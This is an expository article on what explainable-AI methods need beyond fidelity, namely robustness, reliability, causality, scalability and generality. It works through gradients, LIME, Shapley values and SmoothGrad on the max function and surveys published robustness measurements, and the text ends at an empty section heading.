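# What an AI explanation method needs beyond fidelity: reliability, robustness, causality, scalability and generality

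## Explainers and the five requirements

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why an AI model produced a particular output, or how the model works in general. Many models, especially neural networks, learn their behaviour from data and store it in large collections of numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons. High accuracy does not guarantee that a model's reasons are good. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, retell the case of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies solely by the snow in the background, a mistake that an explanation highlighting the snow would have exposed.

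The target model, written f, is the model whose behaviour needs explaining. An explainer is a method that takes the target model, and usually one input x, and returns an explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) writes this explanation as E(f, x). A local explanation covers a single output, such as one refused loan, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole.

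Fidelity, which many papers call "faithfulness", is how correctly an explanation describes what the target model does. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) ranks it as arguably the most important property an explainer can have. Guidotti and colleagues define it as how well the explainer imitates the model. If a small decision tree stands in for a bank's neural network, the tree's fidelity is 95% when it gives the same verdict as the network on 95 of every 100 applications. A faithful tree therefore reproduces the network's mistakes. Subhash and colleagues require more of an explanation, which should capture the model's "true underlying decision-making process". An explanation can meet the first standard and fail the second, because two programs may reach identical answers in quite different ways.

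### Four explainers and one small function

A very small target model can show how the common explainers differ. Let f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2). At the input (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00.

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The most direct way to get one is to take the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount. Near (1.00, 0.99), x1 is the larger input, so the function equals x1. Raising x1 by 0.001 therefore raises the output by 0.001, while raising x2 by the same amount has no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0).

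LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around one input. It generates many altered copies of the input, runs the target model on each, and fits a linear or similarly simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. The explanation depends heavily on how far the copies are from the original. A simplified version of LIME draws the copies from a normal distribution and fits a plane by ordinary least squares. For max, the slopes of that plane are the share of copies in which x1 is larger and the share in which x2 is larger. With a standard deviation of 0.001 in each feature, x1 is larger in almost every copy and the slopes are (1, 0), the same as the gradient. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they are about (0.53, 0.47).

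Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are features. The calculation starts from a baseline input, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. This credit depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. SHAP is a family of tools that compute or estimate these values. For max with a baseline of (0, 0), the calculation uses four outputs: f(0, 0) = 0, f(1.00, 0) = 1.00, f(0, 0.99) = 0.99 and f(1.00, 0.99) = 1.00.

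| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1.00 − 0 = 1.00 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.505 | 0.495 |

The two values add up to 1.00, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. They also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 0.99) instead, x2 never changes and gets a value of 0, while x1 gets 0.01 in either order.

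So the gradient gives x2 no credit and the Shapley values give it almost half. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes such contrasts between explainers on the same input as the "disagreement problem". In this case neither explainer has made an error. The gradient says what a tiny change would do, and the Shapley values share out the distance from zero. Nor does a standard fidelity check settle the matter. An attribution yields no output of its own to compare with the model's, so, as Subhash and colleagues explain, a common approach is to keep the features that the attribution selects, reset the rest to the baseline and run the model again. Both attributions rank x1 first. Keep x1 alone and the output is still 1.00, so both get full marks. (Keep x2 alone and the output is 0.99, which is hardly worse.)

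A language model can also explain its own answer in words when asked. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, classes people's verbal explanations as post-hoc, meaning that they come after the decision, and observes that people may decide by one process and explain by another. The same may be true of a model, because it generates the explanation as further text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the calculation behind the answer. Some verbal explanations are still excellent, such as "the output is the larger of the two inputs", which describes max completely, as neither attribution does. But "the output is the first input" reads just as well and fits (1.00, 0.99) exactly, though it is wrong whenever the second input is larger.

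### Where the requirements come from

Scalability and generality are the oldest of the five requirements, and they began as requirements on explainers. In the 1990s, some researchers tried to translate trained neural networks into readable if-then rules, which is called rule extraction. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) wanted extraction methods to produce comprehensible and faithful results and to scale to networks with large input spaces and many connections. He also wanted them to work without special training of the network or restrictions on its architecture. Craven's method, TREPAN, fits a decision tree to the network's outputs.

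Three years later Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, complained that the technology had made less of an impact than it should have, and urged researchers to take up several commonly overlooked issues, including scalability and generality. Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004), who reproduce the 1999 criteria in *The Truth is in There*, say that most researchers had tested their methods only for comprehensibility, fidelity and accuracy. Craven and Shavlik define scalability as how the algorithm's running time and the comprehensibility of the extracted models vary with the size of the network, the feature set and the training set. Comprehensibility belongs in the definition because a fast algorithm is little help if it produces ten thousand rules for someone to read. A method is more general the less it depends on "special training regimes" or particular network architectures.

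Reliability, robustness and causality come from a different source, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Its starting point is that people want more from a machine-learning system than accuracy, but often cannot measure the rest. For example, nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car should pass. When complete testing is impossible, an explanation of the system's reasoning gives people another way to look for problems. Reliability and robustness, two of the properties they can check, concern whether an algorithm still performs well enough "in the face of parameter or input variation". Causality means that when the system predicts that a perturbation will change the output, the change "will occur in the real system".

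The following year, Guidotti and colleagues listed all five in one sentence as further desiderata for "data mining and machine learning models", with wording close to that of the earlier texts. A model should maintain its performance whatever the parameters or input data, which they call "reliability/robustness" without distinguishing the two terms. It should scale to large inputs, and it should be portable to different data without "special training regimes or restrictions", a phrase from Craven. Their definition of causality is weaker than the 2017 one. It requires only that controlled changes in the input affect the model's behaviour, and any model that does not ignore its input meets that standard. The 2017 definition was more demanding because it required someone to predict the change correctly.

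### From models to explainers

Both texts state these requirements for AI systems or models. Guidotti and colleagues had some reason to do so, because in much of the work they survey, the explanation is itself a model, such as a tree that imitates a neural network. Any requirement for the tree therefore applies to the explanation. An attribution or a sentence is not a model in that sense, so the requirements have to be reworded to cover it.

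Doshi-Velez and Kim already give the reason for applying these requirements to explainers. If people use an explanation to check whether a system is robust or tracks real causes, they also need to check the method that produced it. An explainer whose output varies for reasons unrelated to the model will make a stable model look unstable.

An engineer can test a model's robustness and reliability by varying its inputs and scoring its outputs against the correct answers. Explanations seldom have known correct answers, so the usual test is how well one explanation agrees with another. It is therefore important to distinguish what Subhash and colleagues call model sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes, from explanation sensitivity, which is how much the explanation changes. Either can exceed the other. "Parameter variation" is also ambiguous for explainers,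 since it may refer to the weights of the target model or to the settings of the explainer, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood.

For Doshi-Velez and Kim, causality means that a system's predictions hold when tested in the real world. For an explainer, it means that predictions drawn from the explanation hold when tested, usually by an experiment on the target model. Lipton recounts a well-known case from work by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If an explainer reports that asthma lowers the predicted risk, it is correct about the model, and anyone can confirm this by adding asthma to a patient's record and running the model again. But someone could die if a hospital took the report as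 a claim about patients and used it to decide who gets treated first.

Scalability and generality need no such translation, because Craven originally defined them for explainers.

### One word, several properties

Later papers use the terms in these lists to mean different things. Subhash and colleagues note that one work may call a property robustness while another calls it stability, or even fidelity.

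"Robustness" has at least four uses. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* it is an explainer's ability to give consistent explanations for similar inputs. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call that "stability" and reserve "robustness" for an explainer's ability to withstand small input changes that leave the model's prediction unchanged. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) also includes the condition that the prediction stay unchanged. Most tiny changes meet this condition when the model is a yes-or-no classifier, so the requirement applies to them. But if a model outputs a price to the cent, many small changes alter the output slightly, and on a strict reading the requirement doesn't cover those. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, takes robustness to include sample complexity,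 roughly the number of samples an explainer needs for a dependable answer. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) uses the term to mean that different explanation methods agree with one another, so the gradient and the Shapley values of max would fail because they disagree.

"Reliability" is also used inconsistently. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses it as an umbrella term that covers small input changes as well as retraining. Vilone and Longo apply it to the model in their definition of security. The rule-extraction literature used "consistency" for something close to what reliability means below. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) reports it as the requirement that rules from different training sessions classify test examples the same way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate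 explanations, uses "continuity" instead of "robustness" or "stability" for explainers, partly to avoid confusion with the robustness of models.

The other terms vary less. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* calls generality "generalizability", and *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) calls it "portability". Vilone and Longo define causality as a method's capacity to clarify the relationship between input and output. This definition leaves out the controlled change and is close to a description of explanation in general.

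*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) distinguishes properties, such as robustness, from the metrics used to measure them, and notes that two metrics for the same property can lead to different conclusions. Across eleven earlier surveys, it found that researchers often introduce a metric without saying which property it targets. Readers may therefore learn very little from a high "stability score" until they read its formula.

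From here on, the five words have the meanings in the right-hand column. The middle column gives the 2017 and 2018 versions, interpreted in the natural way, with "reliability" applying to parameters and "robustness" to inputs.

| Requirement | For a model or system | For an explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Performance holds up when the input varies | Nearly identical inputs to one fixed model receive similar explanations |
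| Reliability | Performance holds up when parameters vary | Explanations agree when someone reruns or retrains the explainer, or retrains or slightly alters the target model |
| Causality | The change that the system predicts from a perturbation really occurs | A controlled change has the effect that the explanation predicts |
| Scalability | The model copes with large data and large input spaces | Cost and quality stay acceptable as features, records or model size grow |
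| Generality | The model carries over to other data without special training or restrictions | The explainer applies to a wide range of models, data and tasks without special training or restrictions |

### Why fidelity is not enough

None of the five can replace fidelity. An explainer that returns (0.5, 0.5) for every two-feature model at every input is perfectly robust and reliable, runs instantly, and works on any such model, but it is useless because its output does not depend on the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* makes the same point about its own reliability score, on which a constant explainer gets the maximum. Fidelity cannot replace the five either, as small examples show.

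An explanation can be faithful to a model without being robust. Subhash and colleagues relay a warning from medical imaging research that an attacker could alter a scan imperceptibly, leaving the model's label unchanged but moving the explanation's highlighted pixels away from a malignant tumour. If the explainer computes gradients, the maps for the original and altered scans may both describe the model exactly at those images. A doctor who sees only one map will naturally assume that it holds for any scan that looks the same, and will be wrong.

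Computing exact Shapley values requires averaging over every order of the features. Suppose an explainer saves time by picking one order at random. For max at (1.00, 0.99), it returns (1.00, 0) on about half of its runs and (0.01, 0.99) on the others. Each run is calculated correctly and the long-run average is the true Shapley value, but the explainer is unreliable because the user sees only one run. Changing the target model can also produce conflicting explanations, even if the explainer has no randomness. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its other features include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Reading off the weight describes each model faithfully, but the two descriptions contradict each other about vaccination.

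To test the explanations for causality, we can set x1 to zero in the running example. The output falls by 0.01, from 1.00 to 0.99. Someone who used the gradient to predict large changes would have expected a drop of 1.00, and someone who read the Shapley value as the amount the output would lose without x1 would have expected 0.505. Whether a faithful explanation would have got this right depends on the standard of faithfulness. On the stricter standard of Subhash and colleagues, it arguably would, because anyone who knows the process by which max computes its output can work out the effect of any change. On the imitation standard, it might not, because a stand-in model can match the target on every input in a test set and still be wrong on the altered inputs that an experiment creates.

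Scalability is the easiest requirement to illustrate. A set of rules can imitate a network with 30 yes-or-no inputs perfectly if it has one rule for each combination of inputs, but that takes 2^30 rules, a little over a billion. The set would fail both halves of the 1999 definition because it would take far too long to write and nobody could read it.

Craven describes a 1994 method by Blasig that lacks generality because it requires a network trained with a special penalty, which pushes the weights towards −6, 0 or 6. Each unit of the network then translates directly into a single rule. A bank can't use this method to understand a network it has already trained in the ordinary way. It could train a new network with the penalty, but the new network would probably generalise from the data differently, and the method would faithfully explain only that network, not the one the bank uses.

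## Robustness to small changes in the input

To measure an explainer's robustness, a researcher has to decide which inputs count as nearly identical and how to compare two explanations. Either decision can change how robust the explainer appears.

### Measuring the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Write E(x) for the explanation at input x. For a neighbouring input x′, the ratio is

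‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. The local Lipschitz ratio at x is the largest value that this takes over all x′ within a small distance ε of x. If it is 5, some neighbour moves the explanation five times as far as it moves the input. The measure is local because nobody expects very different inputs to share an explanation.

Take max(x1, x2) again and compare the inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). They are 0.0141 apart, and the output is 1.00 for both.

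| Explainer | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio for this pair | Largest ratio within 0.1 of (1.00, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 | 200 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 | 1.14 |

The gradient's worst neighbour is 0.0071 away, just across the line x1 = x2. The gradient has already flipped completely there, so the ratio doubles.

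On these figures the Shapley values are far more robust, but both explainers swap the ranking of the features. With either explainer, the most important feature is x1 for one input and x2 for the other, so a measure based on rankings gives both the worst possible score. That score seems too harsh for the Shapley values, which only moved from one near-tie to another. But if a bank sends rejected applicants only the most important reason, they will see the swap without knowing that the features were nearly tied.

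The factor of a hundred also depends partly on the units. If the inputs and the output are prices in dollars, converting them to cents makes the inputs (100, 99) and (99, 100), which are 1.41 apart. The gradient still changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, so its ratio for the pair falls to 1. The Shapley values become (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5), and their ratio stays at 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the ratio as unitless. They say no single value is ideal, so they use the ratio to compare explainers, but that comparison is safe only if the explainers' attributions are in the same units.

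Small steps in every direction make little sense when the features are categories, such as yes-or-no answers. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input, using only real records within distance ε. This is trivial to compute, but it does not test any points between the records, and in a sparse dataset a record may have no neighbours at all.

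Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out a different weakness of the original version in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The function max can be written with just one, as max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). Each unit puts a sharp bend in the model, and close to a bend the gradient's ratio has no upper limit. At (1.0000, 0.9999) the ratio is 20,000, although the gradient flips between the same two vectors as before. Near a bend, the ratio therefore mostly measures how close the input is to the bend.

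Their alternative, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r, without the division. It is finite whenever the attributions are bounded, and random sampling can estimate it, but it depends heavily on the radius. For the gradient of max at (1.00, 0.99), it is 0 if r is 0.005 and 1.41 if r is 0.1. For the Shapley values, it is 0.11 at the larger radius. Average sensitivity replaces the largest change with the mean change over random neighbours. With neighbours spread evenly over a disc of radius 0.1, the gradient's average is about 0.64, since a little under half of the disc lies across the line. The average is useful when the concern is ordinary measurement error. It is less useful against an attacker, who needs only one neighbour with a very different explanation, because the average can hide such a neighbour if it is rare.

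Other researchers compare how explanations rank the features. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* averages Spearman's rank correlation between the original ranking and the rankings for about a hundred altered copies, excluding copies that the model classifies differently. It gives the range of this score as 0 to 1, but a rank correlation can fall to −1, as it does for the swapped pair above. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, count how many of the top k features stay in the top k. To show why this matters, they compare explanations for two altered versions of an image. The explanation that was numerically closer to the original kept only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant one kept 92%.

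### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven explainers. Three of them, LIME, SHAP and occlusion, query the model on altered inputs. Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how the output changes. The other four work backwards through the network: saliency maps (plain gradients), gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score layer by layer until it reaches the input.

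Nobody can check every neighbour, so they searched for a bad one within a radius of 0.1. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next point to try based on the results so far. Each search could call the explainer up to 200 times, or 40 times for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The search gives a lower bound, because it may have missed a worse neighbour.

On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points. On MNIST's handwritten digits, random noise barely changed the network's predicted probabilities but changed the explanations substantially, in some cases dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute to the way it groups pixels into patches and selects only a few of them.

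Their best-known case is a photograph of a bull mastiff from ImageNet. The search found an altered copy that people can hardly tell from the original. The classifier still recognised a bull mastiff, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the saliency map looked very different. This example proves that such inputs exist but is little evidence of how common they are, because the images were so large that the researchers could run the search on only a few.

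They concluded that explainers that query the model are less stable than those that use gradients. The unequal budgets do not undermine this, since a shorter search should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable. But Yeh and colleagues later measured max-sensitivity and found SHAP more stable than gradient times input, with 0.35 against 0.56 on MNIST and 0.93 against 1.15 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. I would not treat the 2018 ordering as a general rule.

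### Deliberate attacks

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou look for the worst case. According to *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, their attack changes the explanation as much as possible while keeping the change to the input small and the prediction the same. Yeh and colleagues report that the altered image looks the same to a person even though the saliency map has changed significantly.

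Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker tries to change. Chen and colleagues ran two attacks on gradient explanations. One increased the numerical distance between the old and new explanations, and the other tried to push the top features out of the top k. On ADHD, a dataset of graphs, an ordinary model kept 81.1% of its top 50 features under the distance attack but only 45.5% under the ranking attack. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, it kept 99.7% and 84.2% of its top eight features, respectively. With the distance attack alone, the COMPAS explanations would have seemed almost perfectly robust.

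### Measurements from 2026

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explainers on four models that process documents such as forms and receipts, using eight datasets. The two most robust explainers used the network's attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another part. Integrated gradients and occlusion came next. Maximum and average sensitivity ranked the explainers in much the same way. The rankings for robustness and fidelity agreed less closely. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, came first for robustness, while occlusion came first for fidelity.

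Such rankings may not hold for other data. Integrated gradients did better on these documents than DeepLIFT, another method that works backwards through the network. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* found the reverse on a table of census records, using rank correlation.

A smaller audit shows how a good score can mislead. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, examined models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 30 test cases, repeated this ten times per case, and scored the similarity of the explanations, with 1 meaning no change.

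| Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.902 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost (trees that correct one another's errors) | 0.978 | 0.658 |
| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.738 |

The highest score, 0.978, is partly an artefact. XGBoost's predictions were so confident in some cases that SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero. The formula could not handle a row of zeros, so Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each entry. Two all-zero explanations then count as identical and get the maximum score, even though neither identifies any important features.

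### Why explanations jump

The gradient's behaviour in the running example comes from a sharp bend in the model. The outputs of max at two inputs never differ by more than the distance between those inputs, but its slope jumps as soon as x2 overtakes x1. An explainer that reports slopes therefore changes its explanation abruptly at that point. A rounded bend causes a similar but smaller problem if the slope changes quickly enough.

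Another cause is sampling noise. LIME and many versions of SHAP draw random samples, so they can give different explanations for the same input. The Lipschitz ratio includes both this noise and the effect of changing the input. If two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.01, noise alone produces a ratio of about 10 for inputs 0.001 apart and about 100 for inputs 0.0001 apart. Noise may also explain part of the pattern in the Madagascar audit. SHAP clearly beat LIME on trees, where it has an exact method, but did slightly worse on the neural network, where it had to rely on sampling.

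Some explainers introduce abrupt changes of their own. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, give the example of LIME for tabular data, which can sort numerical values into bins before it fits its simple model. If two age bins meet at 40, applicants aged 39.9 and 40.1 may get completely different explanations, however smooth the model being explained is. With enough samples, two applicants who share every bin get the same explanation.

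The result also depends on how the tester alters the input. Random noise can turn a realistic record into one that could never occur, such as a large flat with a tiny floor area, and the model may behave erratically on such records because the training data contained none. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* therefore moves each record slightly towards real ones. It groups the validation data into clusters of about ten records, picks the most central record of each cluster, and moves the test record's numerical features about 5% of the way towards one of these nearby centres. Each categorical feature has a 5% chance of taking the centre's value.

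The paper says that any robustness score should ideally be higher for realistic alterations than for random ones. This assumes part of the result that the test is meant to measure. Realistic alterations are the right choice for a bank that wants to know whether similar customers will get similar explanations, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker could do, since an attacker has no reason to keep the record realistic.

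### Averaging over noise

One remedy for a jump in the gradient is to average the gradient over a neighbourhood. SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of the input, computes the gradient at each and takes the mean. For max, the gradient is (1, 0) at copies where x1 is larger and (0, 1) at the others. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average is (0.528, 0.472) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.472, 0.528) at (0.99, 1.00). The ratio for the pair falls from 100 to about 5.6, but the ranking of x1 and x2 still swaps, however wide the noise.

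These averages match the slopes that the simplified LIME found for the same function. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that the two methods always converge to the same explanation when they use the same normally distributed noise. Let a be a noisy copy of x and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The slopes of the best-fitting plane are the covariance of a and f(a), divided by σ². This covariance equals σ² times the average gradient (Stein's lemma), so the slopes equal the average gradient.

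They also derived a guarantee that if the length of the model's gradient never exceeds G, the Lipschitz ratio of the averaged gradient is at most G/(2σ). This limit is slightly too small. For max, G is 1, so with σ = 0.1 the limit would be 5, but the actual ratio is 5.6. The error is in the appendix, where the proof treats the total difference between two probability densities as equal to their total variation distance, which is half as large. Restoring the missing factor of 2 gives a limit of G/σ, or 10 in the example. With this correction, wider noise still gives a stronger guarantee, and the guarantee still does not depend on the number of features.

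The guarantee applies to the average over infinitely many copies. With 100 copies, the estimate of 0.528 has a standard error of 0.05, almost as large as the difference between the two inputs. With 10,000 copies, the error is 0.005. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of copies SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas their bound for the simplified LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features. In their experiments, on data with at most 15 features, a few hundred copies were enough for SmoothGrad. But the researchers mostly used noise with a standard deviation of 1, ten times the typical shift they applied to each feature to create neighbours. The two neighbourhoods therefore overlapped almost entirely, so stable explanations were to be expected.

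Smoothing an explanation by averaging can improve both its robustness and its fidelity. Yeh and colleagues measured fidelity with a score they call infidelity, the average squared error when the attribution is used to predict how the output responds to substantial changes in the input. On MNIST, smoothing the plain gradient cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They also proved that smoothing can lower infidelity under certain conditions, roughly when the explanation varies much more than the model does. On CIFAR-10, however, smoothing gradient times input left max-sensitivity at 1.15, though it reduced infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94.

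The running example shows how both scores can improve. Smoothing makes the explanation more accurate across the neighbourhood of the input, though less accurate at the input itself. When x2 rises from 0.99 to 1.19, the output rises by 0.19. The plain gradient predicts no change, while the averaged gradient predicts a rise of 0.094, which is closer. But when x2 rises by only 0.001, the output stays the same, as the plain gradient predicts, and the averaged gradient is wrong.

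### Guarantees from a smooth model

For some explainers, a limit on how fast the model's output can change guarantees robustness. Khan and colleagues prove this for SHAP. Suppose the output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs. When the input moves, each of these outputs shifts by at most L times the distance moved, so their difference shifts by at most 2L times that distance. Combining the Shapley values of d features multiplies this limit by at most √d, so the Lipschitz ratio of SHAP is at most 2L√d.

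For max, L is 1 and d is 2, so the limit is 2.83. The true value is 1.14, well below the limit. The guarantee gets much weaker as the number of features grows. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features, the limit is about 776 times L. Gradients have no such guarantee for any number of features, because a function whose output changes slowly can still have a slope that jumps. This is why the two explainers behave so differently on max.

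A real network may break the limit for some pairs of inputs, so Khan and colleagues also define an explainer's astuteness, which is the probability that two nearby inputs receive explanations no further apart than λ times the distance between the inputs. If the model is smooth for most nearby pairs, SHAP is astute for most pairs too, provided that the model is also smooth on inputs with some features switched off. SHAP uses such inputs in its calculation, and the data may contain nothing like them.

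The predicted minimum held for every combination of dataset, model and explainer that they tested, though it was often far below the measured value. Explainers with better guarantees did not necessarily perform better. RISE, which scores a feature by the model's average output over random subsets that include it, has a limit half as high as SHAP's, but it was the least astute of the three explainers they compared.

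### Training the model for stable explanations

These guarantees suggest making the model smoother. Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a cap on how strongly each layer could amplify changes, and explanations became more stable as the cap tightened.

Replacing the ReLU units with softplus units, which have a rounded bend, works more directly on the gradient. In the running example, a moderately rounded version (with a sharpness setting of 10) reduces the gradient's ratio for the pair from 100 to 5, but it also changes the output at (1.00, 0.99) from 1.00 to 1.06. Unlike SmoothGrad, which alters only the explanation, this method produces a different model, so it cannot help someone who must explain decisions that the old model has already made.

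Chen and colleagues argue that smoothness is not enough, because a very small change in the gradient can reorder two features that are almost equally important. Their training method, R2ET, therefore adds two terms to the usual objective. One rewards a wide gap in importance between the top k features and the rest, and the other penalises curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. The table gives the percentage of top features that remained among the top features after the ranking attack, where k is eight for Adult, Bank and COMPAS and 50 for the other two datasets.

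| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 45.5 |
| Softplus units | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 42.5 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 71.6 |
| R2ET without the curvature penalty | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 60.7 |

No method was best on every dataset. Softplus units gave the best result on COMPAS but did slightly worse than ordinary training on ADHD, and the full R2ET did worse than ordinary training on Bank. Rewarding the gap alone (last row) beat ordinary training on all five datasets, which supports the argument about gaps. Adding the curvature penalty lowered the score on Adult and Bank. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the gaps too, because the version without the penalty separated its top features from the rest more securely on those two datasets.

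## Whether an explanation should be more stable than the model

The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) give max the same output, but the gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Robustness scores count this against the gradient. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A useful explanation of one input also holds for nearly identical inputs.
2. If an explainer gives sharply different explanations for two nearly identical inputs, neither explanation holds for the other input.
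3. So neither explanation is useful.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons for the first premise. First, an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant there, whatever form it takes. Second, if people want to make predictions with the explanation, a robust simple model can stand in for the complex one over a small neighbourhood. Subhash and colleagues add that users often assume an explanation applies to every input that looks the same to them. The premise is therefore about how people use explanations, and someone who only wants a record of how the model handled one application need not accept it. An explanation can also include the conditions under which it holds. "The output equals x1 as long as x1 is the larger" is true at both inputs, but an attribution cannot include that condition.

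The second premise fails for incomplete explanations. Suppose a bank's model refuses two nearly identical applicants who both have low incomes and high debts, and either problem alone would have been enough for a refusal. An explainer that reports only one reason may name income for the first applicant and debt for the second. The applicants may suspect arbitrary treatment if they compare their refusal letters, but each reason is true of both of them. The premise does hold for gradients, because a function has at most one gradient at each point, so (1, 0) is wrong at (0.99, 1.00).

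### When the mechanism changes and the output does not

One objection is that the gradient's instability comes from the model. When x2 overtakes x1, max switches from returning x1 to returning x2. The gradient is exactly right on both sides of the line x1 = x2, and a correct explanation has to change as suddenly as the model does. The smoothed gradient, (0.528, 0.472) at the first input, is much more stable, but it is not the gradient of max at any point.

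This also happens in real networks. Subhash and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that the surface of inputs with the same output is sharply curved, so the gradient can change direction sharply while the output stays constant. For the max function, the inputs with an output of 1.00 form a right angle at (1.00, 1.00), where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

This does not settle the matter, because being faithful need not mean matching the gradient. The infidelity score of Yeh and colleagues tests an attribution on changes to the input of whatever size the tester chooses. They prove that the gradient has the lowest infidelity when the changes are to single features and shrink towards zero. For larger changes, other attributions do better. In the running example, if the changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is exactly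 the gradient smoothed with noise of that size. The table shows each attribution's typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting the change in output at (1.00, 0.99).

| Standard deviation of the changes | Gradient (1, 0) | Smoothed gradient (0.528, 0.472) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.067 |

Yeh and colleagues also prove that an explanation much more sensitive than the model must be unfaithful somewhere nearby. For example, with max, raising x1 by 0.2 raises the output by 0.20 from the first input and by 0.19 from the second, but the gradients at those inputs predict rises of 0.20 and 0. The model responds almost identically at both inputs, so such different predictions cannot both be accurate.

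The theorem compares three quantities. A is the largest average shift in the explanation's predictions when the input moves by up to a radius r. B is the largest shift in the model's output over the same moves, and B′ is the corresponding average shift at the altered inputs used to test fidelity. If A is greater than B + B′, the infidelity at the input or at one of its neighbours is at least

((A − B − B′) / 2)².

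For the gradient of max at (1.00, 0.99), with r = 0.01 and test changes of standard deviation 0.1, A is 0.113, B is 0.010 and B′ is 0.007, so the infidelity must reach at least 0.0023 somewhere within the radius. At the input itself, it is 0.0089. With test changes of standard deviation 0.001, A is only 0.001, which no longer exceeds B + B′, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum. The published formula omits the condition that A must exceed B + B′. When A is smaller, the formula squares a negative number and can give a false minimum.

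If the gradient changes sharply between nearby inputs, it may therefore mispredict the effect of large changes to the input, but that is no reason to doubt its accuracy for tiny changes.

### What smoothing costs

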